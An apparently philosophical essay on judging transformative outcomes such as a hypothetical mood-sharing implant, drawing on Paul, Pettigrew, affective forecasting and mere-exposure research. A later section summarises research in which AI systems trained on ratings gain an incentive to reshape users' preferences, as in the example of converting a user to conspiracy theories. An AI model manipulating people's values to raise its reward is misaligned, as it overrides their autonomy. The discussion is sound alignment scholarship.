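So she can rationally estimate the value of a fruit unlike any she has tasted, which means premise 3 is too strong. Zimmerman and Ullman conclude that trying new things can be rational, but that some of these decisions are harder than others.

A rational estimate can still be a poor guide. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), there is about a 95% chance that the woman will rate the yellow grape above 5. But if an evaluator's best estimate for the implant is +2, with a typical error of 20, the chance that its true value is above zero is only about 54%. The evaluator may be rational to approve the implant on that basis, but her approval is hardly more informative than a coin toss.

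Even the 20 is hard to justify. The grape eater learned how much fruits differ by eating many of them, but nobody has tried anything closely comparable to the implant, so an evaluator has to guess how uncertain to be.

### Authenticity and revelatory value

Paul also replies that people should make major personal choices authentically, by imagining what each future would be like for them. This reply does not depend on how much people can learn from evidence.

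In *Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines a person deciding whether to become a vampire. Her friends are already vampires and tell her they love it, but if she simply took their word, she would be ignoring her own present preferences. Paul's article on parenthood gives a more ordinary example. Anne has always thought having a child would make her miserable, but she decides to have one because evidence from other parents shows it would be best for her. Paul finds this way of deciding bizarre.

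Dougherty and colleagues disagree. They think Anne has changed her mind about what she would enjoy, and for a good reason. They suggest that authenticity requires people to aim at satisfying their own preferences, but does not restrict how they find out what will satisfy them. This is a convincing reading of Anne's case.

Still, people seem to care how they make such decisions. Chan describes a study by Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) in which participants considered two potential partners, one who was a better match on paper and one they felt a stronger connection with. They strongly favored the second and saw the choice as a matter of authenticity. The study shows how people want to choose, but not which partner would have made them happier.

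Paul allows an exception that she calls "reflective replacement". As Villiger explains, when science can predict the value of an experience very accurately, people may rely on the science instead of their imagination. They can authentically refuse heroin, for example, without knowing what it is like. But science can predict the value of taking heroin this accurately because so many people have taken it.

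For other transformative choices, such as becoming a parent, Paul suggests asking whether one wants to discover what the experience is like, rather than whether one would enjoy it. Paul calls the value of this discovery *revelatory value*, and it does not depend on whether the experience turns out to be good. A couple could choose the implant simply because they want to know what sharing moods is like and who they would become.

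Villiger reports three main objections to relying on revelatory value. First, Paul said that an unknown subjective value might outweigh any known value, so it might outweigh revelatory value too. Second, it is unclear what sort of value revelatory value is. If it comes from living through the discovery, nobody can know it in advance, and if it does not, Paul has given no reason why it should decide the matter when other non-experiential values cannot. Third, revelatory value does not help someone choose between two transformative options, such as the mood implant and a rival device that shares memories, because both would reveal something.

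Curiosity seems a poor reason to create a child, and an equally poor reason to approve an implant for a million couples. But the first few couples to use it would be able to tell everyone else what the experience is like, which nobody can do now. Each additional report would add less, so this benefit is a much better reason for a small trial than for a general release.

### How well people predict their feelings

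Psychologists have tested how well people predict their own feelings about future events, a process called *affective forecasting*. In a typical study, people predict how happy they will be a few days after an event, such as a defeat for their football team. After the event, researchers ask the same people or a similar group how happy they are, and compare the answers. Timothy Wilson, Daniel Gilbert and their colleagues found that people usually overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect their happiness, an error called the *impact bias*. One cause is *focalism*, the tendency to concentrate on the event and forget everything else that will be going on. Football fans made less extreme predictions when they first wrote down how they would spend their time in the days after the game.

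Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that part of the bias comes from how researchers ask the question. Before the 2008 American presidential election, they asked students how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3 on a scale from 1 to 9, whether they were asked how happy they would be "in general" or how happy they would be about the result.

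After Obama won, McCain supporters who rated their happiness in general were much happier than the group had predicted (g = 1.44). Here *g* is the difference between the average prediction and the average report, divided by the typical spread of the answers. Those who rated their happiness about the result had predicted it almost exactly (g = 0.05). In a follow-up, at least 75% of students said they had understood the "in general" question as asking about the election. Many people in these studies may therefore have predicted one kind of happiness and later reported another.

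Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies. When researchers asked people some time after an event, the average error was large (g = 0.80) for questions about general happiness and smaller (g = 0.37) for questions about the event itself. *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*, Wilson and Gilbert's 2013 reply, disputed this, and Levine and colleagues answered that the bias was both dead and alive. Levine's group had already accepted that focalism is real, so the dispute is largely about how much of the bias comes from the question researchers ask. For the implant, the question about general happiness probably matters more, since a couple might be pleased with the device whenever they think about it and still have a worse marriage.

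An evaluator who overestimates how strongly people will feel can still make the right decision. The main risk is that she exaggerates the good effects more than the bad ones. The earlier evaluator's total of +2 came from +6 for closeness and −4 for feeling watched. If both feelings turned out half as strong as she expected, the total would be +1, and she would still be right to approve. If only the feeling of being watched fell by half, because couples got used to it, the total would be +4. But if only the closeness fell by half, the total would be −1, and she would be wrong to approve.

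There is only weak evidence that people predict their feelings about familiar events better than their feelings about unfamiliar ones. In *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (Christophe and Hansenne, 2021), 295 people predicted how they would feel about a personal event four weeks away, such as having dinner at a mother-in-law's house or buying a home. Their predictions correlated with their later feelings at 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking and spacing. People who had been through the event more often were not clearly more accurate. Participants generally felt better than they had expected after both good and bad events, so forecasting errors do not always go in the direction the impact bias predicts.

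Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested Paul's claim more directly. In the 84 studies that Levine and colleagues collected, they marked an experience as transformative if it was new in kind to the person and likely to change their preferences. They dropped studies of particular emotions and others that did not fit, and compared the average size of the error in the rest, ignoring its direction.

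| Type of experience | Studies | People | Average error (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative | 4 | 926 | 0.71 |
| Not transformative | 44 | 4,104 | 0.70 |

The difference was not statistically significant, but that alone does not show that the two figures are equal. Mathony and Messerli therefore also ran an equivalence test and found that any difference was probably smaller than 0.24, the smallest effect they had found that psychologists treat as clinically important. They conclude that people predict transformative experiences badly, but no worse than other experiences, so being transformative cannot be what makes an experience hard to imagine.

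This is a serious challenge to Paul, but four studies are a thin basis for a general claim about transformative experiences. The 926 participants make the average for those studies more precise without making the four events more representative. Errors can also differ greatly between similar events. In Levine and colleagues' list, the error is 0.15 in one study of kidney dialysis and 0.84 in one of kidney transplants. Paul could also object that happiness ratings do not capture everything she means by subjective value, as Mathony and Messerli acknowledge.

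For evaluators of the implant, a more important limit is that other people had already had the experiences that were new to the participants. Someone predicting life after a serious diagnosis can draw on what doctors, relatives and other patients have said. This testimony may be why such forecasts were no worse than forecasts about football. The meta-analysis cannot show how well people would have predicted without it.

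People in forecasting studies also usually know whether an event will be good or bad for them. A fan knows that defeat will hurt and only has to judge how much. Part of the 0.70 correlation that Christophe and Hansenne found reflects people's ability to tell welcome events from unwelcome ones. Evaluators of the implant do not know whether the experience would be welcome.

### Choosing for other people

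Paul is mainly interested in people deciding about their own lives, but evaluators of AI proposals usually decide for others, so her demand for authenticity applies less strongly to them. A regulator who approved the implant because she longed to feel her husband's moods would be doing her job badly. She should rely on evidence about the people who will use it. If thousands of couples had already worn the implant and most were glad of it, it would hardly matter that she couldn't imagine the experience herself.

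But the regulator has no such couples to consult, and she has to estimate more than one value, because couples will surely disagree about sharing moods, just as Mary and her guard disagree about sugar and salt. If 70% of couples gained 5 points each and 30% lost 15, the average would be −1, although most couples would be pleased. An evaluator who perfectly imagined being a typical wearer would approve. To judge correctly, she would also have to imagine people unlike her and know how many of them there are.

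Even plentiful testimony sometimes cannot settle a choice. Parents considering a cochlear implant for a deaf child usually have to decide before the child is three. They can talk to adults who grew up deaf and to adults who grew up with an implant, but nobody has had both childhoods, so Mill's competent judges do not exist here either. Chan suggests that neither group can say what the other life would have been worth to them. The parents can still compare how people in each group feel about their own lives, a comparison that evaluators of the mood implant cannot make.

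A regulator might avoid some of the difficulty by making the implant available and letting each couple decide. Couples know their own marriages better than she does, and respect for their freedom is a reason to let them choose. But they would face Paul's original problem, and doctors would need their informed consent. Villiger describes a similar dispute over therapy with psychedelic drugs. Some ethicists doubt that patients can properly consent to an experience they cannot anticipate, while others think a more thorough consent process would be enough. That process could include conversations with former patients, but the first couples to receive the implant would have no former patients to consult.

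## Judging outcomes that would change the judges

Even if the first couples knew exactly what living with the implant is like, they could still disagree with their later selves about whether to have it. Imagine a woman, Nadia, who values having moods that nobody else can feel. She correctly predicts that after five years with the implant she would barely care about this, would love being so close to her husband, and would be glad she had accepted it. She refuses it anyway, because she does not want to become someone who has stopped caring about emotional privacy.

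Nadia's verdicts before and after the implant would conflict, even though she has the facts right and knows how both lives would feel. The implant would change her values, and each verdict would fit the values she held at the time. Someone who thinks privacy matters whether or not people care about it could say that the later Nadia is mistaken. But they would need an argument about privacy, because the two verdicts alone do not show which is right.

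Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes a person's core preferences or values. According to Marcus Arvan's entry in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020), the philosopher R. A. Briggs argues that the difficulty comes from the shift in preferences, which can happen without any new kind of experience. If Briggs is right, knowing exactly what the implant is like would not solve Nadia's problem.

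### Big decisions and lost ideals

In *Opting*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory with Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She thinks decision theory fails for some "big" personal decisions, which have four features. They transform a person's beliefs and values, and they are practically irrevocable. The person knows both and believes she has a real choice. Afterwards, she continues to judge the life she chose against the option she rejected.

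The implant could have all four features even if surgeons could remove it safely. Removing it might not restore Nadia's concern for privacy, and once she had changed, she might not want it removed.

Ullmann-Margalit's main argument concerns a person's *rationality base*, her term for the beliefs and desires we use to judge whether that person's actions are rational. A big decision replaces so much of this base at once that a choice could be rational by the old base and irrational by the new one. A rational choice is usually understood as the one that best satisfies a person's desires given their beliefs, and she concludes that this idea does not cover such cases. People who face them are not irrational as a result, since there may be no rational method for them to violate.

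She also describes people who *drift* through big decisions by making a series of small ones. A couple might use the implant to share moods during an illness, then at weekends, and eventually all the time. They could become people who approve of constant sharing without ever having decided to.

Nadia might try to settle the matter by asking which values she would prefer to have. In *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because parenthood had made his friends boring. He had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. His preferences about what sort of person to be had also changed. Ullmann-Margalit answers the question of whether he chose correctly with more questions, including "Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

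When people's preferences seem to change, their underlying preferences may stay the same, though Richard Pettigrew (2021) doubts that this is true in every case. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* describes someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety. This person may have wanted physical pleasure all along, and only the source of it changed. Nadia may similarly have always wanted to feel safe in her marriage, first through privacy and later through openness. But people who did not want children and then adopt one often come to value the child above almost everything else, and it is hard to say what single preference they had throughout.

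Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who tries to bind his later self. He will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise that she never will, even if he changes his mind. He regards his ideals as essential to him, so a man without them would be only a "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

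If the young man had asked his wife never to give him cigarettes, she could ignore his later begging because addiction clouds judgement. But Parfit supposes that nothing clouds the middle-aged man's judgement, and most people think that someone of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him. His wife may still feel bound, because she made the promise to the young man she married and believes that this man no longer exists to release her from it.

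Nadia could make a similar arrangement by asking her surgeon to remove the implant after five years, whatever she says by then. Most surgeons would rightly refuse to operate on an unwilling patient. Their refusal would respect her authority over her body at that time, but it would not show that her later verdict on the implant is better than her earlier one.

### Weighing earlier and later selves

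Pettigrew suggests treating a person as a group made up of her selves at different times. The present self decides, but should do so on behalf of the whole group. Each self has a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how much that self values it, and the present self should decide using a weighted average of these numbers.

Suppose Nadia rates life with the implant at −5 now and would rate it at +8 after five years. Both selves rate life without it at 0. If we ignore her past selves and let *w* be the weight of her later self, the group's rating is:

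(1 − *w*) × (−5) + *w* × 8 = 13*w* − 5

This is positive when *w* is greater than 5/13, or about 0.385. With equal weights the total is +1.5, so Nadia should accept the implant, although she does not want it now. If her later self gets a weight of 0.3, the total is −1.1 and she should refuse.

Nadia may not know how her values would change. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she would come to rate the implant at +8 and a 30% chance that she would rate it at −10. Her later self's expected rating falls to +2.6, and the weight she must give that rating to accept the implant rises to about 0.66. As Chan explains, Pettigrew would estimate these probabilities from evidence about how other people's preferences changed, but no such evidence exists yet for the implant.

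Choosing the weights is even harder. Susanne Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that, on Pettigrew's theory, rational weights need to do little more than add up to one. Nadia could give her later self a weight of either 0.3 or 0.5, and the two weights lead to opposite decisions.

Pettigrew does think some weights are more reasonable than others. In a 2021 post on the blog Open for Debate, he argues that people owe their future selves some weight because their decisions affect them. They may also owe some to past selves who made sacrifices for them. A post on OUPblog illustrates how it can go wrong to count only present values or to give future values full weight. Someone who loves Disney World would probably waste his money if he considered only his present tastes and bought a year's pass that becomes valid when he turns 80. But if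 he has to write a will today that he can never change, and expects to drift towards politics he now abhors, he will not want to give his future views full weight.

A person could give less weight to future selves whose values differ more from her own. But then she would rarely choose anything that would change her values much, even if she considers the new values perfectly reasonable. The post calls this parochialism.

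Burri raises a different problem for the rule Pettigrew defends in his book. In Burri's example, Fernando can commit now to giving 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he follows the rule and gives more weight to the self he is closest to, he will commit the money to charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. If she follows the same rule, she will commit the money to portraits, although her later values are arguably better.

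Nadia's case has the same structure. Favouring present values would protect her privacy, but the same rule would lead someone else, who longs to give up her privacy, to accept the implant and later miss her privacy badly. To choose good weights, Nadia has to judge whether the change in her values would be an improvement, which is most of what she wanted help with.

Chan summarises two objections Paul makes to Pettigrew's proposal. The first is that the proposal treats future selves as if they were other people. When Nadia thinks about her future, she wants to know what will happen to *her*, and averaging her preferences with a stranger's does not answer that question. Chan's own work on Pascal's wager, the argument that it is worth believing in God for the chance of infinite happiness, gives a sharper example. If faith would turn an atheist into a different person in every way that matters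 to him, the believer's happiness may give the atheist no self-interested reason to believe.

This objection is weaker for a regulator, who is deciding for other people anyway. But she has even less right than Nadia to decide how to weigh Nadia's future values against her present ones.

Paul's second objection is that the selves' ratings may not be comparable, so +8 from the later Nadia may not mean as much as +8 from the present one. Pettigrew replies with his "matching intervals" solution, which tries to put the two utility functions on the same scale. Suppose we are confident that avoiding a day of toothache matters equally to both Nadias. If the present Nadia counts this as 2 points and the later one counts it as 4, we should halve the later Nadia's numbers. Her +8 becomes +4, and the weight her ratings need for Nadia to accept rises from 0.385 to 0.556. With equal weights, Nadia would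 now refuse.

The method needs something whose importance the implant would not change. Toothache may be a poor choice, because with the implant her husband would share her misery. Ordinary transformations leave the importance of many things unchanged, but the more an outcome changes people, the fewer such things there are to use.

Briggs's alternative gives preferences a person actually has at some point in her life, whether now or later, priority over those she would have had if she had chosen differently. This is appealing, because it is odd to worry about disappointing a self who will never exist. But Nadia's choice determines which preferences become actual, so either option could look right once she had chosen it. If she accepts the implant, she will come to love it, and that preference will count in its favour. If she refuses, she will remain content with her privacy, and the self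 who would have loved the implant will never exist.

### When later approval is a poor test

People who approve of an outcome after living with it know more about it than they did before, but their values may also have changed. Voorhoeve argues that any measure of welfare based on satisfying preferences has serious drawbacks in such cases. Judging a change by a person's current preferences disregards how she would see her own interests afterwards, while judging it by her later preferences may mean using values that are very alien to her now.

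People sometimes approve of their circumstances because they have adapted to them. Arvan describes *adaptive preferences* as ones that are rational for someone in a given situation, even though better preferences exist. Someone who suddenly becomes poor may be wise to learn to want less, but she would have been better off not becoming poor. An implant wearer whose husband notices even her slightest irritation might stop wanting privacy because wanting it would make her miserable. Her contentment would be real, but it would show that she had coped well, which people can also do in bad situations.

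Choosing can also change preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. People also persist with failing plans because they have already invested in them. Couples who had paid for surgery and told their families about it would have reasons to like the implant that had little to do with its merits.

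Expectations can have a similar effect. According to *predictive processing*, a theory in cognitive science, the brain constantly predicts its own sensations and combines these predictions with incoming signals. Some evidence suggests that people who expect to enjoy something tend to enjoy it more. If so, anyone who cannot predict a transformative experience should perhaps at least be optimistic about it, because optimism may improve the experience. That may be good advice for patients, but it complicates the test. An AI system that describes the implant glowingly could raise approval beforehand and, by raising expectations, afterwards too, so the two verdicts could agree because the same description caused both.

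Governments sometimes use *nudges*, which steer people's choices without removing options, for example by listing one option first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew describes a version of this test in which a nudge is acceptable if people are happy about it once they learn how it worked. He then imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push him into adopting a child, which he firmly opposes. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad when he learns what the government did. The nudge passes the test, even though it seems to clearly violate his autonomy.

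Sunstein now accepts that the criterion has limits. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that it gives no unique answer for some transformative experiences, because people might be happy with either choice. If 90% of couples with the implant were glad they had it, and 90% of similar couples without it were glad they had refused, we couldn't tell from these figures which choice was better.

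Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with many different views of a good life recognise. For the implant, the list might include health, friendship and the freedom to switch the device off. This would help because Nadia could agree, both before and after getting the implant, that losing her friends would be bad. But some people would want emotional privacy on the list and others would not, so the method works best for effects that people dispute least.

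### AI systems that change what people want

An AI system can earn higher ratings by satisfying people's preferences or by changing those preferences to favor what it does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies when a system trained on people's ratings has an incentive to change their preferences.

The model extends a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes an action *a*, the world moves from state *s* to state *s*′, and the system receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). Here the reward is *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where θ stands for anything about the person that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. A conflict arises when no way of acting is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

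One example involves a man called Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100 each time. Suppose the system does it three times:

- By Bob's initial values, the total is −100 − 100 − 100 = −300.
- By the values he has at each step, it is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.
- By his final values, it is 100 + 100 + 100 = +300.

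A system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of values and cannot return from the second to the first. If the person's average rating could be sufficiently higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change. Any initial objection lowers the ratings only once, so enough later approval will outweigh it.

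In Bob's story this looks like obvious manipulation, but the same numbers could describe a student who hates practising the violin and grows to love it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right objective. Nadia's −5 and +8 likewise do not show whether the implant would corrupt her or help her grow.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

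| Objective | Which ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's ratings at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The ratings she ends up with | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The ratings she starts with | Can lock in her early views |
| Natural shifts reward | The ratings she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on those |
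| Constrained real-time reward | Her ratings at each moment, with influence on her values forbidden | May leave the system able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | Her immediate rating only | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of ratings chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of ratings she could come to have | May permit only inaction |

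Initial reward corresponds roughly to approval before an outcome changes the judges, and final reward to approval afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think the usual form of RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Relying on initial values is not safe either. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, and an AI assistant motivates him to become one. He finds that he hates the life, but a system that still follows his original ambition will keep pushing him to write.

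ParetoUD is the most cautious attempt to avoid choosing between selves. It allows only what Carroll and colleagues call *unambiguously desirable* behaviour, which scores at least as well as the system doing nothing under every reward function the person has or could come to have. From the behaviours that pass, it selects one that no other can beat under one reward function without scoring worse under another. Nadia's present self rates the implant below doing nothing, so ParetoUD would rule it out. This protects her from manipulation, but the same rule would stop an AI tutor from teaching the violin to a child who would rather not learn.

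Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. They remain fairly optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. This is somewhat reassuring for everyday assistance, where people roughly agree on what counts as manipulation, but that agreement may not extend to a device that works by changing how two people feel.

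Kanwal and Tran develop the idea into what they call constructive alignment. They treat alignment as a problem of controlling how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, and would limit how far and how fast a system may shift them. They also want people's values to stay coherent and grounded in evidence, and want people to endorse the changes on reflection. Limits on speed seem useful, because they would give Nadia time to notice what was happening to her. But the man who feared becoming a boring parent endorsed the change only after it had happened, so someone still has to decide whether reflective endorsement can come that late.

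### Asking a better-informed self

We could ask what Nadia would want if she knew everything relevant and reasoned perfectly, instead of choosing between her present and later selves. The philosopher Peter Railton developed this idea in *Moral Realism* (1986). In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of him, "Lonnie-Plus", would want him to drink clear fluids instead. For Railton, what is good for a person is what such a version of him would want him to want in his actual situation.

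The advisor helps Lonnie because their values are the same. They both want him to feel better, and the advisor knows more about dehydration. An advisor for Nadia would need to know what it is like to live both with and without the implant, and that knowledge might change the advisor's values too.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that no single advisor could have all the experiences needed to compare very different lives, because some experiences depend on not having had others. A woman who grew up in an Amish community, unaware of the other lives open to her, experiences that life in a way that someone who has tried them all cannot. The advisor could live each life in turn, forgetting the previous ones, and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubts that someone who suddenly remembered so many conflicting lives could be trusted to judge them.

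Connie Rosati adds in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what people can appreciate depends on their character. An advisor who could fully appreciate every possible life might have to be so different from Nadia that her advice would have no special authority for Nadia. These objections are strongest against the claim that an advisor's preferences determine what is good for a person. Nadia could still learn a great deal from a version of herself who had lived both ways, as she could from a wise friend.

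The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to everyone at once. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It should act mainly where these extrapolated wishes agree. Such an AI would try to predict what people would conclude about the implant after much more thought and experience, so it would not need to ask whether they approve of it today.

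The prediction depends on which experiences it includes. An extrapolated Nadia who has lived with the implant may approve because it changed her, while one who has not may still lack what she needs to judge it. Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's proposal as a form of privileged reward, which leaves designers to decide whose ratings are correct. Yudkowsky also discussed letting a human "Last Judge" look at the predicted result and veto it. That person would be in much the same position as an evaluator of the implant, approving or rejecting a world that nobody had lived in.

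In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith notes that a person could reflect alone or with others, read different books in a different order, or become vastly more intelligent, and that each process might leave her with different values. He sees no obvious fact about which process has final authority. To choose one, she has to rely on her current values, which idealisation was supposed to correct. He also imagines a hugely enhanced version of himself, "galaxy Joe", whose goals might strike him as alien, and asks why he should defer to it.

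Carlsmith still thinks idealised selves can be a useful source of advice. Suppose an AI system could reliably predict what a hundred better-informed versions of Nadia would say, and 60 recommended the implant while 40 warned against it. Nadia could ask what each group had come to care about and whether she admired it, and she might reasonably side with the 40.

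## How people's liking responds to new things

Evaluators can't consult a hundred better-informed Nadias today, so they rely partly on whether a proposal appeals to them. Psychologists have studied people's immediate reactions to new things for more than a century, mostly with pictures, tunes and nonsense words. They have found that liking depends partly on things that have little to do with quality, such as how often people have seen something or which number they heard first.

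### Familiarity and liking

The *mere exposure effect* is the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even if nothing good came of it. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, tested it in three experiments. In the first, 72 people practised pronouncing 12 nonsense words, seeing each word up to 25 times. Zajonc then told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess whether each meant something good or bad. He varied which words each person saw often, so the effect could not come from some words sounding nicer. Every word got better ratings from people who had seen it at least five times than from people who had seen it at most twice. If exposure made no difference, the chance of this would be (1/2)<sup>12</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000.

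In the second experiment, people only looked at characters resembling Chinese ones, and the effect appeared for 11 of the 12 characters. In the third, people rated how much they might like the men in yearbook photographs, and the effect appeared for 9 of the 12 photographs.

Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two raised them about as much as going from ten to twenty. A few repetitions should therefore matter most for things people have never encountered, which includes most unprecedented proposals.

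Zajonc suggested that people are wary of anything new, and that this wariness fades when nothing bad happens. That is a sensible way to learn whether a strange animal is dangerous, because it could bite at any encounter. But an evaluator who reads about the mood implant ten times without harm has learned nothing about its safety, because reading about it could not have hurt her.

The effect has held up fairly well, with limits. In 2017, R. Matthew Montoya and colleagues combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rose with exposure and then fell after many repetitions, at least for things people see. The effect is more doubtful for faces. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with about 50 younger and 50 older adults. Chow and colleagues found substantial evidence against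 any effect of repetition on liking. People may be reluctant to say they dislike someone based on their face, so this result does not rule out an effect for other things.

How much people like something may also depend on how often they see the alternatives. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, replicated the basic effect, but found that when an image was shown nine times, people liked it more if the other images were shown less often. In the experiment that separated relative from absolute frequency, the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. If this carries over to proposals, an evaluator who reads ten pages about the implant and one paragraph about couples therapy may lean towards the implant just because it stands out.

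### Does familiarity reveal quality?

In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting showed students Impressionist paintings for a few seconds each during a course. He showed lesser-known works four times as often as famous ones. These students preferred the lesser-known works more often than students who had not seen the pictures did. Cutting concluded that exposure explains a good deal about which paintings become famous.

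But all of Cutting's paintings were arguably good. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, repeated the experiment with landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and works by Thomas Kinkade, an American whom one critic accused of "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". More than 100 students took part, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*. Some paintings appeared once and others four or five times. The students liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them. The university also reports that they liked Millais's more, but the researchers themselves say only that liking for Millais's did not decline in the same way.

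Meskin and colleagues think people noticed more of what was bad about Kinkade's work as they saw more of it. If they are right, repeated exposure could make evaluators more reliable, because it would raise approval of good proposals and lower approval of bad ones.

There are other explanations. Mrkva and Van Boven found that exposure also makes evaluations more extreme, so a mild dislike of Kinkade could have deepened without anyone noticing anything new. The two painters also differ in many ways besides quality. Meskin and colleagues considered the painter Armen Eloyan for a follow-up but dropped him because his work grew on them, which by their criterion meant it was not bad. Researchers can't fairly test whether people come to dislike bad art if they exclude bad art that they themselves have come to like.

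The philosopher Bence Nanay points out in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism* that Cutting's students often answered in under a second. The philosopher Richard Wollheim spent about two hours with a painting before judging it. First impressions are probably related to considered judgements, but the experiments mostly measure first impressions.

Even if exposure does reveal quality in paintings, it may not do so for proposals. A Kinkade painting contains everything a viewer needs to judge it. Someone who rereads the implant proposal might notice that it includes no way to switch the device off, but she won't learn what shared moods are like.

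### The inverted U

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that new, complex or surprising things raise people's *arousal* (how alert and stimulated they are), and that people usually enjoy a moderate amount of it. Liking should therefore rise with novelty and then fall, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, reviewed 57 studies from 115 years of research. They judged 50 compatible with the inverted U, five mixed and two incompatible. However, they counted results as compatible even if they fit only a segment of the curve, such as a steady rise or a steady fall, so the theory was hard to contradict.

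In *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, 94 people heard five pieces of music ten times each over three weeks. Their liking peaked at intermediate levels of unusualness and complexity, an inverted U, but rose steadily with familiarity. *Examining Complexity across Domains* describes considerable evidence against the inverted U, both in music and in other areas, including studies that found a straight line or no clear relationship. The part of Berlyne's theory about arousal has more support. *Berlyne Revisited* notes that people reported more arousal from unusual or complex things even in studies that did not find the inverted U.

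In *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour instead of ratings. They let 32 people and 12 budgerigars choose where to stand or perch, and each place triggered a different sequence of tones or silence. People stayed an average of 6.28 seconds with patterns that changed occasionally, 6.12 seconds with random tones and 5.50 seconds with one repeated pattern. The budgerigars also stayed longer with the changing patterns than with the other two, although they liked silence best. The human differences are small, and the experiment varied complexity, which is not the same as novelty.

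An average can also hide large disagreements. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) asked 30 people to rate 144 computer-generated patterns. Average liking formed an inverted U, with its peak at medium complexity, but 20 people generally preferred simpler patterns and the other 10 preferred more complex ones.

Suppose, for example, that 20 people rate simple, medium and complex patterns 7, 6 and 2, and another 10 rate them 2, 6 and 7. The averages are about 5.3, 6 and 3.7, so the medium patterns score highest even though they are nobody's favourite. A panel of evaluators could likewise settle on a milder version of the implant, which shares moods only at weekends, although most members would rather have the full version or none.

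### Designs that are new but recognisable

The industrial designer Raymond Loewy thought that products should be "most advanced, yet acceptable". Hekkert and colleagues (2003) tested this idea by studying how liking depends on typicality (how well a product represents its category) and novelty. According to CogSci Summaries, people in the first of three studies judged pictures of sanders, telephones and teakettles. Typical designs are rarely novel, so the benefits of typicality and novelty tend to mask each other.

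Researchers can separate them with a *partial correlation*, which estimates how closely two things go together when a third is held constant. Suppose liking has a correlation of 0.4 with typicality and 0 with novelty, and novelty has a correlation of −0.8 with typicality. (These figures are invented.) Novelty seems not to matter, but its partial correlation with liking is:

(0 − (−0.8 × 0.4)) ÷ √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.4²)) ≈ 0.58

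Hekkert and colleagues found in all three studies that, among equally typical designs, people clearly preferred the more novel ones. People liked novelty as long as it did not make a design less typical, and experts weighed novelty and typicality in much the same way as other people.

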